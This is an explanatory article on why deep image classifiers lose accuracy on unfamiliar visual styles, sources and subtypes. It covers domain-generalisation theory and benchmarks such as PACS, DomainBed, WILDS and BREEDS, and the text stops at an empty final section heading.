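# Why deep networks fail on unfamiliar visual styles and subtypes, and what out-of-distribution tests reveal

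## What it means to test a classifier on unfamiliar images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a developer trains such a network to tell dogs from cats, and all the dog examples are colour photographs of poodles or terriers. The network does well on new photographs of these breeds. The developer then gives it a photograph of a Dalmatian and a pencil drawing of a poodle.

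A person would easily recognise a dog in both the Dalmatian photograph and the drawing, but each picture is unfamiliar to the network in a different way. The Dalmatian picture is an ordinary photograph of a *subtype* (a kind within a class) that the training set lacks. The breeds in this example come from Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry's *BREEDS* (2020), a set of tests that hold out subtypes. The drawing shows a breed that is common in the training set, but in a *style* (how the object is depicted) that the training set lacks. The network may well classify one picture correctly and not the other, because the Dalmatian requires criteria for "dog" that reach beyond two breeds, while the drawing requires criteria that still work without colour or the texture of fur.

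A *source*, or *domain*, is a set of images that share an origin or a style, such as the tissue slides from one hospital, the pictures from one wildlife camera, or a collection of pencil sketches. (Papers on adapting models to new data often use "source" only for the training data and call the test data the "target".) A *held-out split* divides the data so that a whole source, style or subtype appears only in the test set.

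*In-distribution (ID) accuracy* is the share of correct answers on new images from the same distribution as the training images (in the example, photographs of poodles, terriers and cats). *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the same classification task with images from a different distribution. A network has one ID accuracy but a separate OOD accuracy for each test distribution, so an OOD figure means little unless the reader knows which images the test used.

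### Features, head and training

An image passes through the network as numbers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, and a *feature* is any one of these. Some features respond to something recognisable, such as an edge or a patch of fur, and many have no obvious name. The full set of features at one layer is a *representation*; the word usually refers to the last layer before the output. The final layer, or *head*, turns that representation into one score per class. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, write the whole predictor as $f = w \circ \phi$, where $\phi$ computes the features and $w$ classifies them. If the head is linear, the score for class $k$ is

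$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The vector $w_k$ holds one weight per feature and $b_k$ is a constant, so all the head can do is add up evidence, with each feature counting for or against "dog" at a fixed rate.

The network can therefore misclassify the pencil drawing for two reasons. Its features may respond so differently to a pencil outline that the representation no longer separates drawn dogs from drawn cats. Or the representation may still separate them, but the head puts most of its weight on features that only photographs activate. Researchers can't tell from the wrong answer alone which failure occurred, which is a large part of why they disagree about the cause.

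Training sets the weights in both parts. A *loss* $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the correct label is $y$; the usual choice for classifiers is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation (ERM)*, looks for weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

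Training minimises the average loss over all the training images. If one image in a hundred is a drawing, drawings supply one hundredth of the terms in that average. If the training set has no drawings, the loss doesn't depend on how the network classifies them, so training can produce any behaviour on drawings that is compatible with fitting the photographs well.

Few developers start from random weights. *Pretraining* is initial training on a large, usually general collection of images, often with a different objective from the final task. *Fine-tuning* continues from the pretrained weights on images for the final task, usually with a new head and with all the layers free to change. This complicates the dog example, because a network pretrained on thousands of drawings has drawings in its training data even if the fine-tuning set contains only photographs.

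A *linear probe* is a new linear classifier that a researcher trains on the features of a network whose weights are frozen. Researchers usually use probes for measurement, and what a probe measures depends on its training images. A probe trained on photographs and tested on drawings shows whether a rule learned from photographs carries over. Training the probe on labelled drawings instead tests whether a weighted sum of the network's features is enough to identify the class of a drawing. If this second probe succeeds where the network's original head failed, that suggests the problem is in the head. Zhao (2026) notes a fact that limits this inference in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory: a probe can pick up a concept that the network itself doesn't use.

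### Expected loss under two distributions

Call the distribution of training images and their labels $P$. The *risk*, or expected loss, of a classifier under $P$ is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, or one minus the accuracy. The average loss on the training images tends to underestimate the risk, because training fits the weights to those images, but the average on a fresh sample from $P$ is an unbiased estimate. Much of classical learning theory concerns the gap between the training average and the risk. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) reviews bounds on this gap, and the standard ones assume that training and test images share a distribution.

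Now let the test images come from another distribution, $Q$. The risk $R_Q(f)$ has the same formula with $Q$ in place of $P$, and Zhao writes it as $R_P(f)$ plus a term for the price of changing distributions. Nothing so far keeps that term small. It helps to follow Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, who treat both distributions as mixtures of domains. Let domain $d$ make up a share $p_d$ of the training distribution and $q_d$ of the test distribution, and let $R_d(f)$ be the classifier's risk on that domain. Then

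$$R_P(f) = \sum_d p_d R_d(f), \qquad R_Q(f) = \sum_d q_d R_d(f)$$

and it follows that $R_Q(f)$ is at most $R_P(f)$ multiplied by the largest ratio $q_d / p_d$. Take a training distribution with 1 per cent drawings and a test with nothing else. The ratio is 100, so a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate in training conditions could be wrong on every test image without contradicting the bound. (It would only have to fail on all the drawings and on no photograph.) With a held-out style $p_d$ is zero, the ratio is infinite, and the bound is empty.

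Zhao gives a short proof that no cleverer argument can rescue the guarantee, and the dog example is enough to show how it works. Imagine two worlds with identical photographs and identical labels for them. In the first, drawings of dogs are labelled "dog" and drawings of cats are labelled "cat". In the second, the labels on the drawings are swapped. A developer with only photographs gets the same training set in both worlds and so ends up with the same classifier. Whenever that classifier labels a drawing correctly in one world, it is wrong in the other. If drawings make up 40 per cent of the test images, the errors on drawings in the two worlds add up to 40 per cent of the test set, so in at least one world the classifier gets 20 per cent or more of the test set wrong. Training on the drawings without their labels would not help, because the drawings are the same in both worlds.

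The second world is absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how drawings relate to photographs, such as that the outline of a dog means "dog" in both. The photographs alone cannot rule it out. More generally, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, with no data from the test domain, one has to assume that something stays constant between the training and test domains. Different training methods rely on different assumptions about what stays constant.

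Ben-David and colleagues proved the best-known positive result, which Zhao also sets out. For a two-class problem and a family $H$ of possible classifiers, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + D + \lambda$$

where risk means error rate. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest combined error, on $P$ and $Q$ together, that any single classifier in the family achieves. To get $D$, take two classifiers from the family, find how often they disagree on training images and how often on test images, and note the difference; $D$ is the largest such difference over all pairs. The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$. On test images, $h$ errs only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on test images exceeds the rate on training images by at most $D$, and on training images they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up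 gives the bound.

So "related" means that one classifier can do well on both distributions, and that no two classifiers in the family agree on one distribution but disagree on the other. In the perverse world, the problem for any classifier that uses outlines is $\lambda$, while for deep networks in the ordinary world it is more likely to be $D$. A large enough family will contain two networks that agree on nearly every photograph and disagree on nearly every drawing, which puts $D$ close to 1. The bound is then useless for predicting error, and is better read as a list of conditions for a classifier to work on the new distribution.

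### Changed images and changed labels

Researchers distinguish a change in the labelling rule, as in the perverse world, from a change in the images. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The Dalmatian and the pencil poodle are both examples. Under *concept shift*, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. If one collection counts wolf-dog hybrids as dogs and another does not, labelling a photograph of a hybrid "dog" is correct only in the first. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change while the images within each class look the same as before, as when dogs go from half the pictures to nine tenths.

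In most of the image collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled to compare training methods, only the images change from domain to domain, as far as they can tell. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, in which the link between colour and label differs between domains. A drop in accuracy on Colored MNIST means something different from a drop on sketches, because a rule that was correct in training is no longer correct.

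*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) argues that nearly all real-world shifts mix the three kinds in unknown proportions. The paper covers tabular data, but the same seems just as likely for images. A new hospital may bring a different slide scanner, more patients with tumours, and pathologists who draw the line between benign and malignant differently.

Even when the labelling rule is fixed, tests differ in whether they contain anything absent from training. Koh and colleagues use *domain generalisation* for tests on domains absent from training, and *subpopulation shift* for tests on groups that the training set contains in different proportions. Santurkar and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for subtypes missing from training altogether, which is closer to what Koh and colleagues call domain generalisation. In the mixture formula, subpopulation shift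 allows a small $p_d$ in Koh and colleagues' sense, but requires $p_d = 0$ in Santurkar and colleagues' sense. *Domain adaptation* is easier than domain generalisation because the developer gets some images from the test domain in advance, usually without labels.

### Labelling an unfamiliar image and flagging it

All of this assumes that the correct label for the unfamiliar image is on the list. If the list is "dog" and "cat", a photograph of an aeroplane has no correct label, and the most a system can usefully do is decline to answer. *OOD detection* is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution, and *OOD generalisation* is the task of labelling such an input correctly. According to Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tests of generalisation keep the list of classes fixed, whereas work on detection mostly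 concerns new classes, for which the model should make no prediction. In a driving example from *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023), a system trained in sunshine should still label a car in snow as a car, but should reject a deer if "deer" was never among its classes.

New classes and changed appearance are different problems, and a detector can look for either. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system at night, where every object may belong to a known category but a warning is still useful because accuracy is likely to fall. The terminology is inconsistent. Yang and colleagues call the arrival of new classes *semantic shift*, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also classifies it as "concept shift", and Zhao uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden circumstance or mechanism behind the data.

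A network can be good at flagging unfamiliar images but bad at classifying them, or the reverse. A detector can flag every pencil drawing as unfamiliar without recognising any of the dogs in them. Zhao gives the medical example of a classifier that abstains on every image from a new scanner. The answers it does give are excellent, but it doesn't help the patients whose scans it leaves unclassified. A classifier may also label drawings well but be very bad at flagging aeroplanes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is to be expected, because training on cats and dogs does not require a network to form features that mark an aeroplane as neither. If the aeroplane happens to activate features that separate dogs from cats, the network may label it a dog with high confidence.

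### Why people must be able to do the task

A low score on unfamiliar images counts against a classifier only if a better score was possible. Some drawings are so sparse that nobody could say whether they show a dog or a fox, and some subtypes are so unusual for their class that the label is a matter of convention. Errors on such pictures are faults of the test. Santurkar and colleagues therefore require the training and test images to pose the same task, and they had people attempt it before testing networks on it. If people label the pictures reliably, the pictures contain enough information to identify the class and the labelling rule from training still applies, so a drop in accuracy is due to the classifier and its training.

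The training set may still not have contained enough to learn the task. A person who recognises a poodle drawn in pencil has been looking at drawings since childhood and has very likely seen a Dalmatian too, whereas the network in the example had only photographs of two breeds. Koh and colleagues accept that no model can generalise to arbitrary shifts and say that a benchmark has to be possible to solve. They therefore supply training images from several domains and record which domain each image came from, so that a training method has at least some evidence of what changes between hospitals or cameras and what stays the same.

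## Tests that hold out a source or a visual style

In the simplest test with an unfamiliar source, a researcher trains a classifier on one collection of images and tests it on another that contains the same kind of object. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, did this with six collections then in wide use, all with labelled cars. They trained a classifier on each collection to find the images that contain a car, then tested it on all six. They measured average precision, which reaches 100 when the classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on new images from their own collection and 27.5 on images from the other five.

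This drop occurred between photo collections that were all meant to represent ordinary visual surroundings, most of them gathered from the internet. Torralba and Efros suggest several reasons for it. Some collections contain more street scenes and others more landscapes. Photographers also favour certain views and subjects, so the cars in Caltech-101 mostly appear from the side, while ImageNet has a lot of racing cars. Labellers disagree about where a category ends, so part of the drop may be concept shift. The images without a car also differ between collections, and a classifier may learn to separate cars only from one collection's backgrounds. When the researchers kept the test objects the same but took the other test images from all six collections, performance fell by about 20 per cent for three of the collections.

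Scores sometimes went up on unfamiliar images. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet pictures scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, because people are very easy to find in two of those. Classifiers trained on other collections averaged only 13.1 on ImageNet. A difference in score between the old and new test images can therefore reflect how hard the new images are as well as how unfamiliar they are.

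These classifiers used hand-designed features, so their scores are outdated, but a second experiment in the same paper remains more relevant. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve collections an image came from, and it was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with deep networks and much larger collections. They used YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the right collection for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent. As a control, Liu and He randomly divided a single collection into several parts and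 trained networks to tell them apart. The networks could succeed only by memorising individual images, which soon became impossible as the number of images grew. The differences between the real collections are therefore general patterns, even though people find them hard to see.

Networks also pick up such patterns when nobody trains them to. Liu and He froze a network that had been trained on the pooled images without any record of their origin, and a linear probe fitted to its features identified the collection correctly 78 per cent of the time. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, measured how much information about an image's domain the features of three widely used image networks contain, and found a substantial amount in all three. They argue that this information hinders object recognition in new domains. It need not,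 since a classification head can give little weight to the features that reveal the source, so one has to test recognition on a new source to find out whether it does.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

When a dataset has several sources, researchers can hold out each one in turn as the unfamiliar source. PACS, which Da Li and colleagues published in 2017, has 9,991 images in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. All four contain the same seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person).

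In *leave-one-domain-out* testing, each domain in a dataset is held out in turn as the test set. With four domains, a researcher might first hold out the sketches and pool the other three. The researcher trains several networks on most of the pool, using different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and keeps the network that does best on the remaining images, called the validation set. The researcher tests this network on the sketches only after choosing it. The researcher then returns the sketches to the pool, holds out the cartoons and starts again from the original weights. Four rounds produce four accuracies, one from each chosen network, which papers usually average into one score.

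Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz followed this procedure with ERM. Their networks correctly classified 97.2 per cent of the held-out photographs, 84.7 per cent of the paintings, 80.8 per cent of the cartoons and 79.3 per cent of the sketches, and the average was 85.5 per cent. The error rate on sketches was more than seven times the error rate on photographs.

The score for photographs, however, is weak evidence of how networks handle unfamiliar styles. The networks were ResNet-50s (a standard design with 50 layers) pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, mostly photographs, so holding out the photographs of PACS did not make photographs new to them. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), ERM with all the pretrained layers frozen still reached 93.2 per cent on photographs but only 37.6 per cent on sketches, so pretraining provides most of what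 is needed to classify the photographs of PACS.

The four accuracies also don't measure how much accuracy drops on an unfamiliar style. Measuring that requires an in-distribution figure for comparison, such as the accuracy on sketches of a network trained on other sketches, and the usual table of results doesn't include one. Sketches also differ from photographs in several ways, since they have no colour, little texture and usually no background. A low score on sketches isn't enough to tell which of these differences caused the errors.

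### What the other collections vary

PACS and Office-Home mainly vary in visual style, and DomainNet varies in style on a much larger scale. VLCS and TerraIncognita contain only photographs and vary in where the photographs came from. The table gives the ERM accuracy that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained on each domain when they held it out.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Accuracy on each held-out domain (%) | Average |
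|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo 97.2, art 84.7, cartoon 80.8, sketch 79.3 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Caltech-101 97.7, VOC2007 74.6, SUN09 73.4, LabelMe 64.3 | 77.5 |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | real 76.6, product 75.8, art 61.3, clip art 52.4 | 66.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | four camera locations: 56.9, 49.8, 42.1, 35.7 | 46.1 |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | real 59.6, clip art 58.1, sketch 49.8, painting 46.7, infographic 18.8, quick drawing 12.2 | 40.9 |

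VLCS takes its four domains from the six collections that Torralba and Efros compared in 2011. Deep networks pretrained on ImageNet did well on Caltech-101, which was also easy in 2011, but misclassified more than a third of the LabelMe images. Their error rate was higher on LabelMe than on the sketches in PACS, even though LabelMe consists of photographs and VLCS has fewer classes. Some of these errors may reflect differences in labelling. Torralba and Efros also noticed that small objects often hide part of the car in LabelMe pictures, which would make those pictures harder for any classifier.

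Office-Home shows everyday objects as artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. In TerraIncognita, each domain is a camera trap, a fixed camera that takes a picture when an animal passes. Pictures from one camera have much the same background, so a network can learn to associate a species with that background. Accuracy at a new location is far lower than for the styles in PACS, even though the classes and the visual style stay the same.

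Accuracy on DomainNet varies widely between styles, which the average doesn't show. The styles include infographics, which surround the object with text and charts, and quick drawings, which are rough doodles that people made in a few seconds for an online game. Networks got about half the sketches right but only one quick drawing in eight. Random guessing among the 345 classes would get one in 345. Some of the doodles are probably too crude for people to name either, in which case part of the error is due to the test.

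Leave-one-domain-out testing requires new training runs for every held-out domain. Two other tests avoid this by using ImageNet photographs as the fixed training source. ImageNet-Sketch, from 2019, contains about 50,000 sketches of the thousand classes in the standard ImageNet task. ImageNet-R, from 2021, contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 of those classes. Researchers can use these tests to compare hundreds of existing networks without training anything.

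The task also differs because training on the photographs, paintings and cartoons of PACS gives a network some evidence of what changes between styles, whereas training on a single source gives almost none. Both tests also depend on the training set containing almost no sketches or paintings, which is doubtful for networks trained on the open web.

### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of training methods meant to outperform ERM on held-out domains. Most papers compared a new method with scores copied from older papers, even though the network, the processing of training images and the amount of tuning differed between papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared codebase, to run the methods under the same conditions. The first version, from July 2020, compared nine methods. The 2021 conference version compared fourteen, including ERM, and required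 training about 58,000 networks.

They used seven collections: the five in the table and two artificial ones made from handwritten digits. For every method and every held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the study three times, redrawing the settings and all other random choices, so that a method could not win through one lucky search. All the methods used the same networks and, except on the digit collections, the same random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images.

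The specialised methods differ in what they assume stays constant between domains. CORAL, for instance, penalises differences between training domains in the averages and correlations of the features. Group DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest current error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same linear head is best in every training domain.

None of these methods improved much on ERM. With settings chosen on validation images from the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6 per cent over the seven collections. CORAL had the highest average, 67.5 per cent, and IRM and Group DRO scored below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no advantage over ERM was statistically significant. They also point out that many of the methods behave almost exactly like ERM at some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero, which helps explain why so many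 scored nearly the same.

ERM also did about as well as the best published methods. On the four collections with enough earlier results, it averaged 81.9 per cent, while the best published score on each averaged 81.6. On PACS, a method called RSC had a published score of 87.8, higher than ERM's 85.5, but it scored 85.2 when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran it themselves.

The choice of network affected accuracy more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 lowered ERM's average by 3.7 points. That average includes the two collections of digits, for which the network stayed the same, and on the other five collections the drop was about five points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on held-out domains depends mainly on the network's original accuracy on ImageNet.

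With DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz established that a reported gain of two or three points on PACS is weak evidence for a method unless the same researchers tuned ERM just as carefully. They say their result does not refute the earlier work and that some methods might still beat ERM with better implementations. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) goes further, describing DomainBed as having revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

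### Choosing a model without the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, validation images come from the same distribution as the test images, so the network that does best on one will probably do well on the other. A held-out domain breaks this link. DomainBed implements three ways of choosing a network:

- *Training-domain validation* keeps the network that does best on new images from the training domains. It relies on accuracy there being a good guide to accuracy on the test domain.
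- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* repeats the whole test inside the training domains. With sketches as the test domain, a researcher trains on photographs and paintings and validates on cartoons, then rotates, and finally retrains on all three domains with the settings that had the best average. It relies on the new domain differing from the training domains in roughly the way that they differ from one another.
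- *Test-domain validation* keeps the network that does best on labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle and do not regard it as a valid way to compare methods.

Averages over the seven collections, in per cent, depend on the choice:

| Validation | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6 | 67.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
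| Test domain (oracle) | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 66.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of these rules, but in their own figures CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation. That rule gave every method in the table a lower average than training-domain validation did, possibly because the validation networks train on one fewer domain than the final network does.

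The oracle raises ERM's average accuracy by about two points, and its accuracy on TerraIncognita by almost seven, from 46.1 to 53.0. DomainBed uses a fifth of the test domain's images to choose the network and the rest to compute the final score, so the network is not scored on the images used to choose it. The extra accuracy comes from choosing the candidate network that happens to suit the new domain.

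A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 20 networks do equally well on the training domains, but their accuracies on sketches are normally distributed around 79 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points. Validation on the training domains can't distinguish between the networks, so a network chosen that way will average 79 per cent on sketches. The best of 20 lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the network by its accuracy on sketches gives nearly 85 per cent. That is the chosen network's true accuracy on sketches, but it overstates what the training method achieves on an unseen style, because a developer without labelled sketches could not have identified that network.

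If this is the mechanism, a larger search should raise only the oracle's score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 combinations of settings on PACS instead of 20. ERM's score with training-domain validation stayed about the same (85.5 before, 85.2 after), while its oracle score rose from 86.7 to 88.0. To limit the effect, DomainBed restricts the oracle to the final state of each network. Also using the test domain to pick the best point in training adds many more candidates, and so more room for inflation.

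The problem is worst in Colored MNIST, one of the two digit collections, which has two classes. A digit's colour matches its label 90 per cent of the time in one domain, 80 per cent in another and only 10 per cent in the third. Its shape predicts the label 75 per cent of the time in every domain. With the third domain held out, ERM gets 10.0 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because the network has learned to go by colour. IRM, designed for this kind of case, gets 10.2 per cent with training-domain validation and 58.5 per cent with the oracle.

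Training-domain validation selects the wrong network here, because on images from the training domains a network that relies on colour is right about 85 per cent of the time and one that relies on shape only 75 per cent. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and ERM on the training domains would report a gain of over 48 points for IRM. The gain falls to about 30 points when both are tuned on the test domain, and almost disappears when both are tuned on the training domains. Since the selection rule can decide the result, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method as incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

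*Moment Alignment* (2025), which proposes a new training method, reports oracle scores in its main text and training-domain scores in an appendix. It argues that the oracle is the more realistic choice because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a few images from the new setting. That is probably true of practice, but a hospital with enough labelled slides to choose between 20 networks could also train on those slides. A fair comparison would then have to include ERM with the same slides in its training set. The oracle score measures performance when developers have some labelled data from the new domain, so it can't replace a score on a domain for which they have none.

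Information about the test domain can also leak in through the design of a method. A researcher who tries ten ideas on PACS and publishes the one that worked has used all four of its domains for selection, even if each run followed the rules. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies how to choose among saved states of a network without the test domain, using 540 training runs with 51 saved states each. It guards against this leak by developing its main criterion on PACS and fixing it before moving to Office-Home and TerraIncognita. It also labels comparisons as exploratory if any choice in them was not settled beforehand.

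### Newer comparisons and real sources

The DomainBed scores are now a historical baseline, though papers still use them or very similar ones. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists ERM averages of 83.8 on PACS, 66.6 on Office-Home, 47.2 on TerraIncognita and 41.6 on DomainNet, all within two points of the 2021 figures. Some newer methods in its tables average higher on PACS, up to 86.4.

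An average across styles can hide poor performance on the one that matters most. In the same paper, the method DynMoE averages 85.2 on PACS and beats ERM by about three points on photographs and paintings and five on cartoons, but on sketches it scores 71.7 against ERM's 77.1. Whether it transfers better than ERM depends on the unfamiliar style, and four domains are too few to predict the result on a fifth. The error bars in these tables don't cover this uncertainty, because they come from repeated training on the same domains.

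The training set-up can also affect which method scores higher. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* beats ERM by more than two points on PACS when the pretrained layers stay frozen. With all layers fine-tuned and photographs held out, it scored 95.0 and ERM scored 95.1. Photographs leave little room for improvement, so this result does not show how the methods would compare on sketches.

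A more serious change since 2021 is that many methods now start from CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and score much higher. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, re-evaluated such methods on DomainBed's collections and found that all of them still did poorly on images that CLIP had not already matched well with their class names.

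Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that the collections pose realistic problems, because someone who wants to classify cartoons can collect and label some. They suggested hospitals and cities as better sources to hold out, since a developer can't collect data in advance from every place where a system might be used. WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, is a set of ten datasets built around such cases. Each dataset has one fixed division into training, validation and test sources, with no rotation, and the results include both ID and OOD accuracy.

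The iWildCam dataset has pictures from 323 camera traps, with 48 of the cameras reserved for the test. An ERM network correctly classified about 76 per cent of new pictures from the training cameras and about 72 per cent from the test cameras. Koh and colleagues prefer macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and gives every species equal weight. Macro F1 fell from about 47 to 31. Accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, including pictures with no animal, so the larger drop in macro F1 suggests that the change of camera worsened recognition of the rarer species most.

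Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals, the validation slides from a fourth and the test slides from a fifth. A developer can therefore choose a network by its accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital without using any data from the test hospital. ERM networks trained from random weights reached about 93 per cent accuracy on other patches from the training hospitals, about 85 per cent at the validation hospital and about 70 per cent at the test hospital, where accuracy also varied by several percentage points between training runs. Part of the gap between the validation and test hospitals arises because the networks were chosen for their accuracy at the validation hospital, but the test hospital's slides may also look less like the training slides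 than the validation hospital's do.

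## Tests that hold out subtypes of a class

A subtype test changes which kinds of object represent each class while keeping the image source and style the same. For example, a network that learned the class "dog" from poodles and terriers might be tested on Dalmatians. By contrast, when a classifier moves to a new hospital or camera, every picture it receives looks slightly different.

Building such a test requires knowing the subtype in every picture, but a dataset with the label "dog" seldom records the breed. Santurkar and colleagues started instead from the standard ImageNet task, where many of the thousand classes are single breeds or species. The researchers grouped these classes into *superclasses*, so that bloodhounds and papillons both became dogs, and kept the original labels as a record of the subtype. They then randomly divided the subtypes of each superclass into two sets with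 no overlap. A network trains on photographs of one set, labeled only by superclass, and is tested on sorting photographs of the other set into the same superclasses.

### Building the superclasses

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so the classes were already grouped. But things with related meanings can look nothing alike, such as umbrellas and roofs, which WordNet puts together under "covering". Its branches also differ greatly in detail (the one below "dog" is 25 times as large as the one below "cat"), so words at the same depth are not equally specific. Some words have several parents, which would put one photograph in two classes. In an earlier automatic grouping based on WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common.

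Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They removed groupings that have no visual meaning, moved the others until those at the same depth were about equally specific, gave each a single parent, and dropped the ImageNet classes that didn't fit. A program can then generate tests at whatever depth the researcher chooses. It takes the superclasses at that depth, leaves out any with too few subtypes, draws the same number of subtypes for each of the rest, and makes the random split.

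LIVING-17, for example, has 17 kinds of animal with four subtypes each. A network trains on two of the four and is tested on the other two. The training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. For bears, the network learns from sloth bears and American black bears and has to recognise brown bears and polar bears as bears. Random guessing would get about 6 per cent right.

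The other three tests have the same design. ENTITY-13 uses broad superclasses such as "mammal" and "garment", ENTITY-30 uses narrower ones such as "carnivore" and "fruit", and NON-LIVING-26 uses only non-living things, such as balls, fences and hats.

### How much accuracy networks lose

Santurkar and colleagues trained six network designs with ERM. The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50s in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on the test subtypes after they retrained the final layer on labelled photographs of those subtypes.

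| Test | Superclasses | Subtypes in each | New photos of training subtypes | Photos of test subtypes | Test subtypes, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 20 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 8 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 4 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | 4 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

The drops range from 29 to 46 percentage points, and Santurkar and colleagues put them at more than 30 per cent in most cases. Networks that were more accurate on the training subtypes generally also kept a larger share of that accuracy on the new ones (their *relative accuracy*). The four tests are hard to compare because narrower superclasses have more similar subtypes, which makes the shift smaller, but also give the network more classes to separate and fewer images of each.

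Retraining the last layer recovered about four fifths of the drop on LIVING-17 and a little under three fifths on ENTITY-13. The frozen features therefore contained a good deal of information about animals and objects that the network had never seen, and a weighted sum could use it. Networks trained on the test subtypes from the start did better, so some information was still missing or hard to extract. This result matters for the dispute over whether the features or the last layer cause the failure. However, the last column does not show accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes, because the new last layer was trained on labelled examples of them. Its figures are also slightly inflated, because Santurkar and colleagues picked the best of 13 learning rates by test accuracy.

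### The comparison with people

Santurkar and colleagues paid online workers to try the task, to find out whether it was reasonable. Each worker saw 20 photographs from each of two superclasses, all showing training subtypes, and then sorted 12 new photographs into the two groups. The workers weren't told the names of the superclasses, so they had to rely more on what the pictures showed and less on what they knew about, say, reptiles.

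The workers' accuracy fell only slightly when the new photographs showed test subtypes instead of training subtypes. On ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17, the difference was within the margin of error. For a fair comparison, Santurkar and colleagues gave the best network, a DenseNet-121, the same two-way choice by comparing only its probabilities for the two superclasses. It was more accurate than the workers on training subtypes but less accurate on test subtypes.

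The two-way design weakens this check. Santurkar and colleagues paired each superclass with three others at random, and most random pairs in LIVING-17 are easy, such as dogs and beetles. A person who can tell a papillon from a beetle might still hesitate between a white wolf and a Great Pyrenees, and the network has to choose among all 17 superclasses at once. The experiment shows that the superclasses make visual sense to people and that the networks' performance drops more than people's does, but it didn't measure how people would score on the full test.

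### Attempts to reduce the drop

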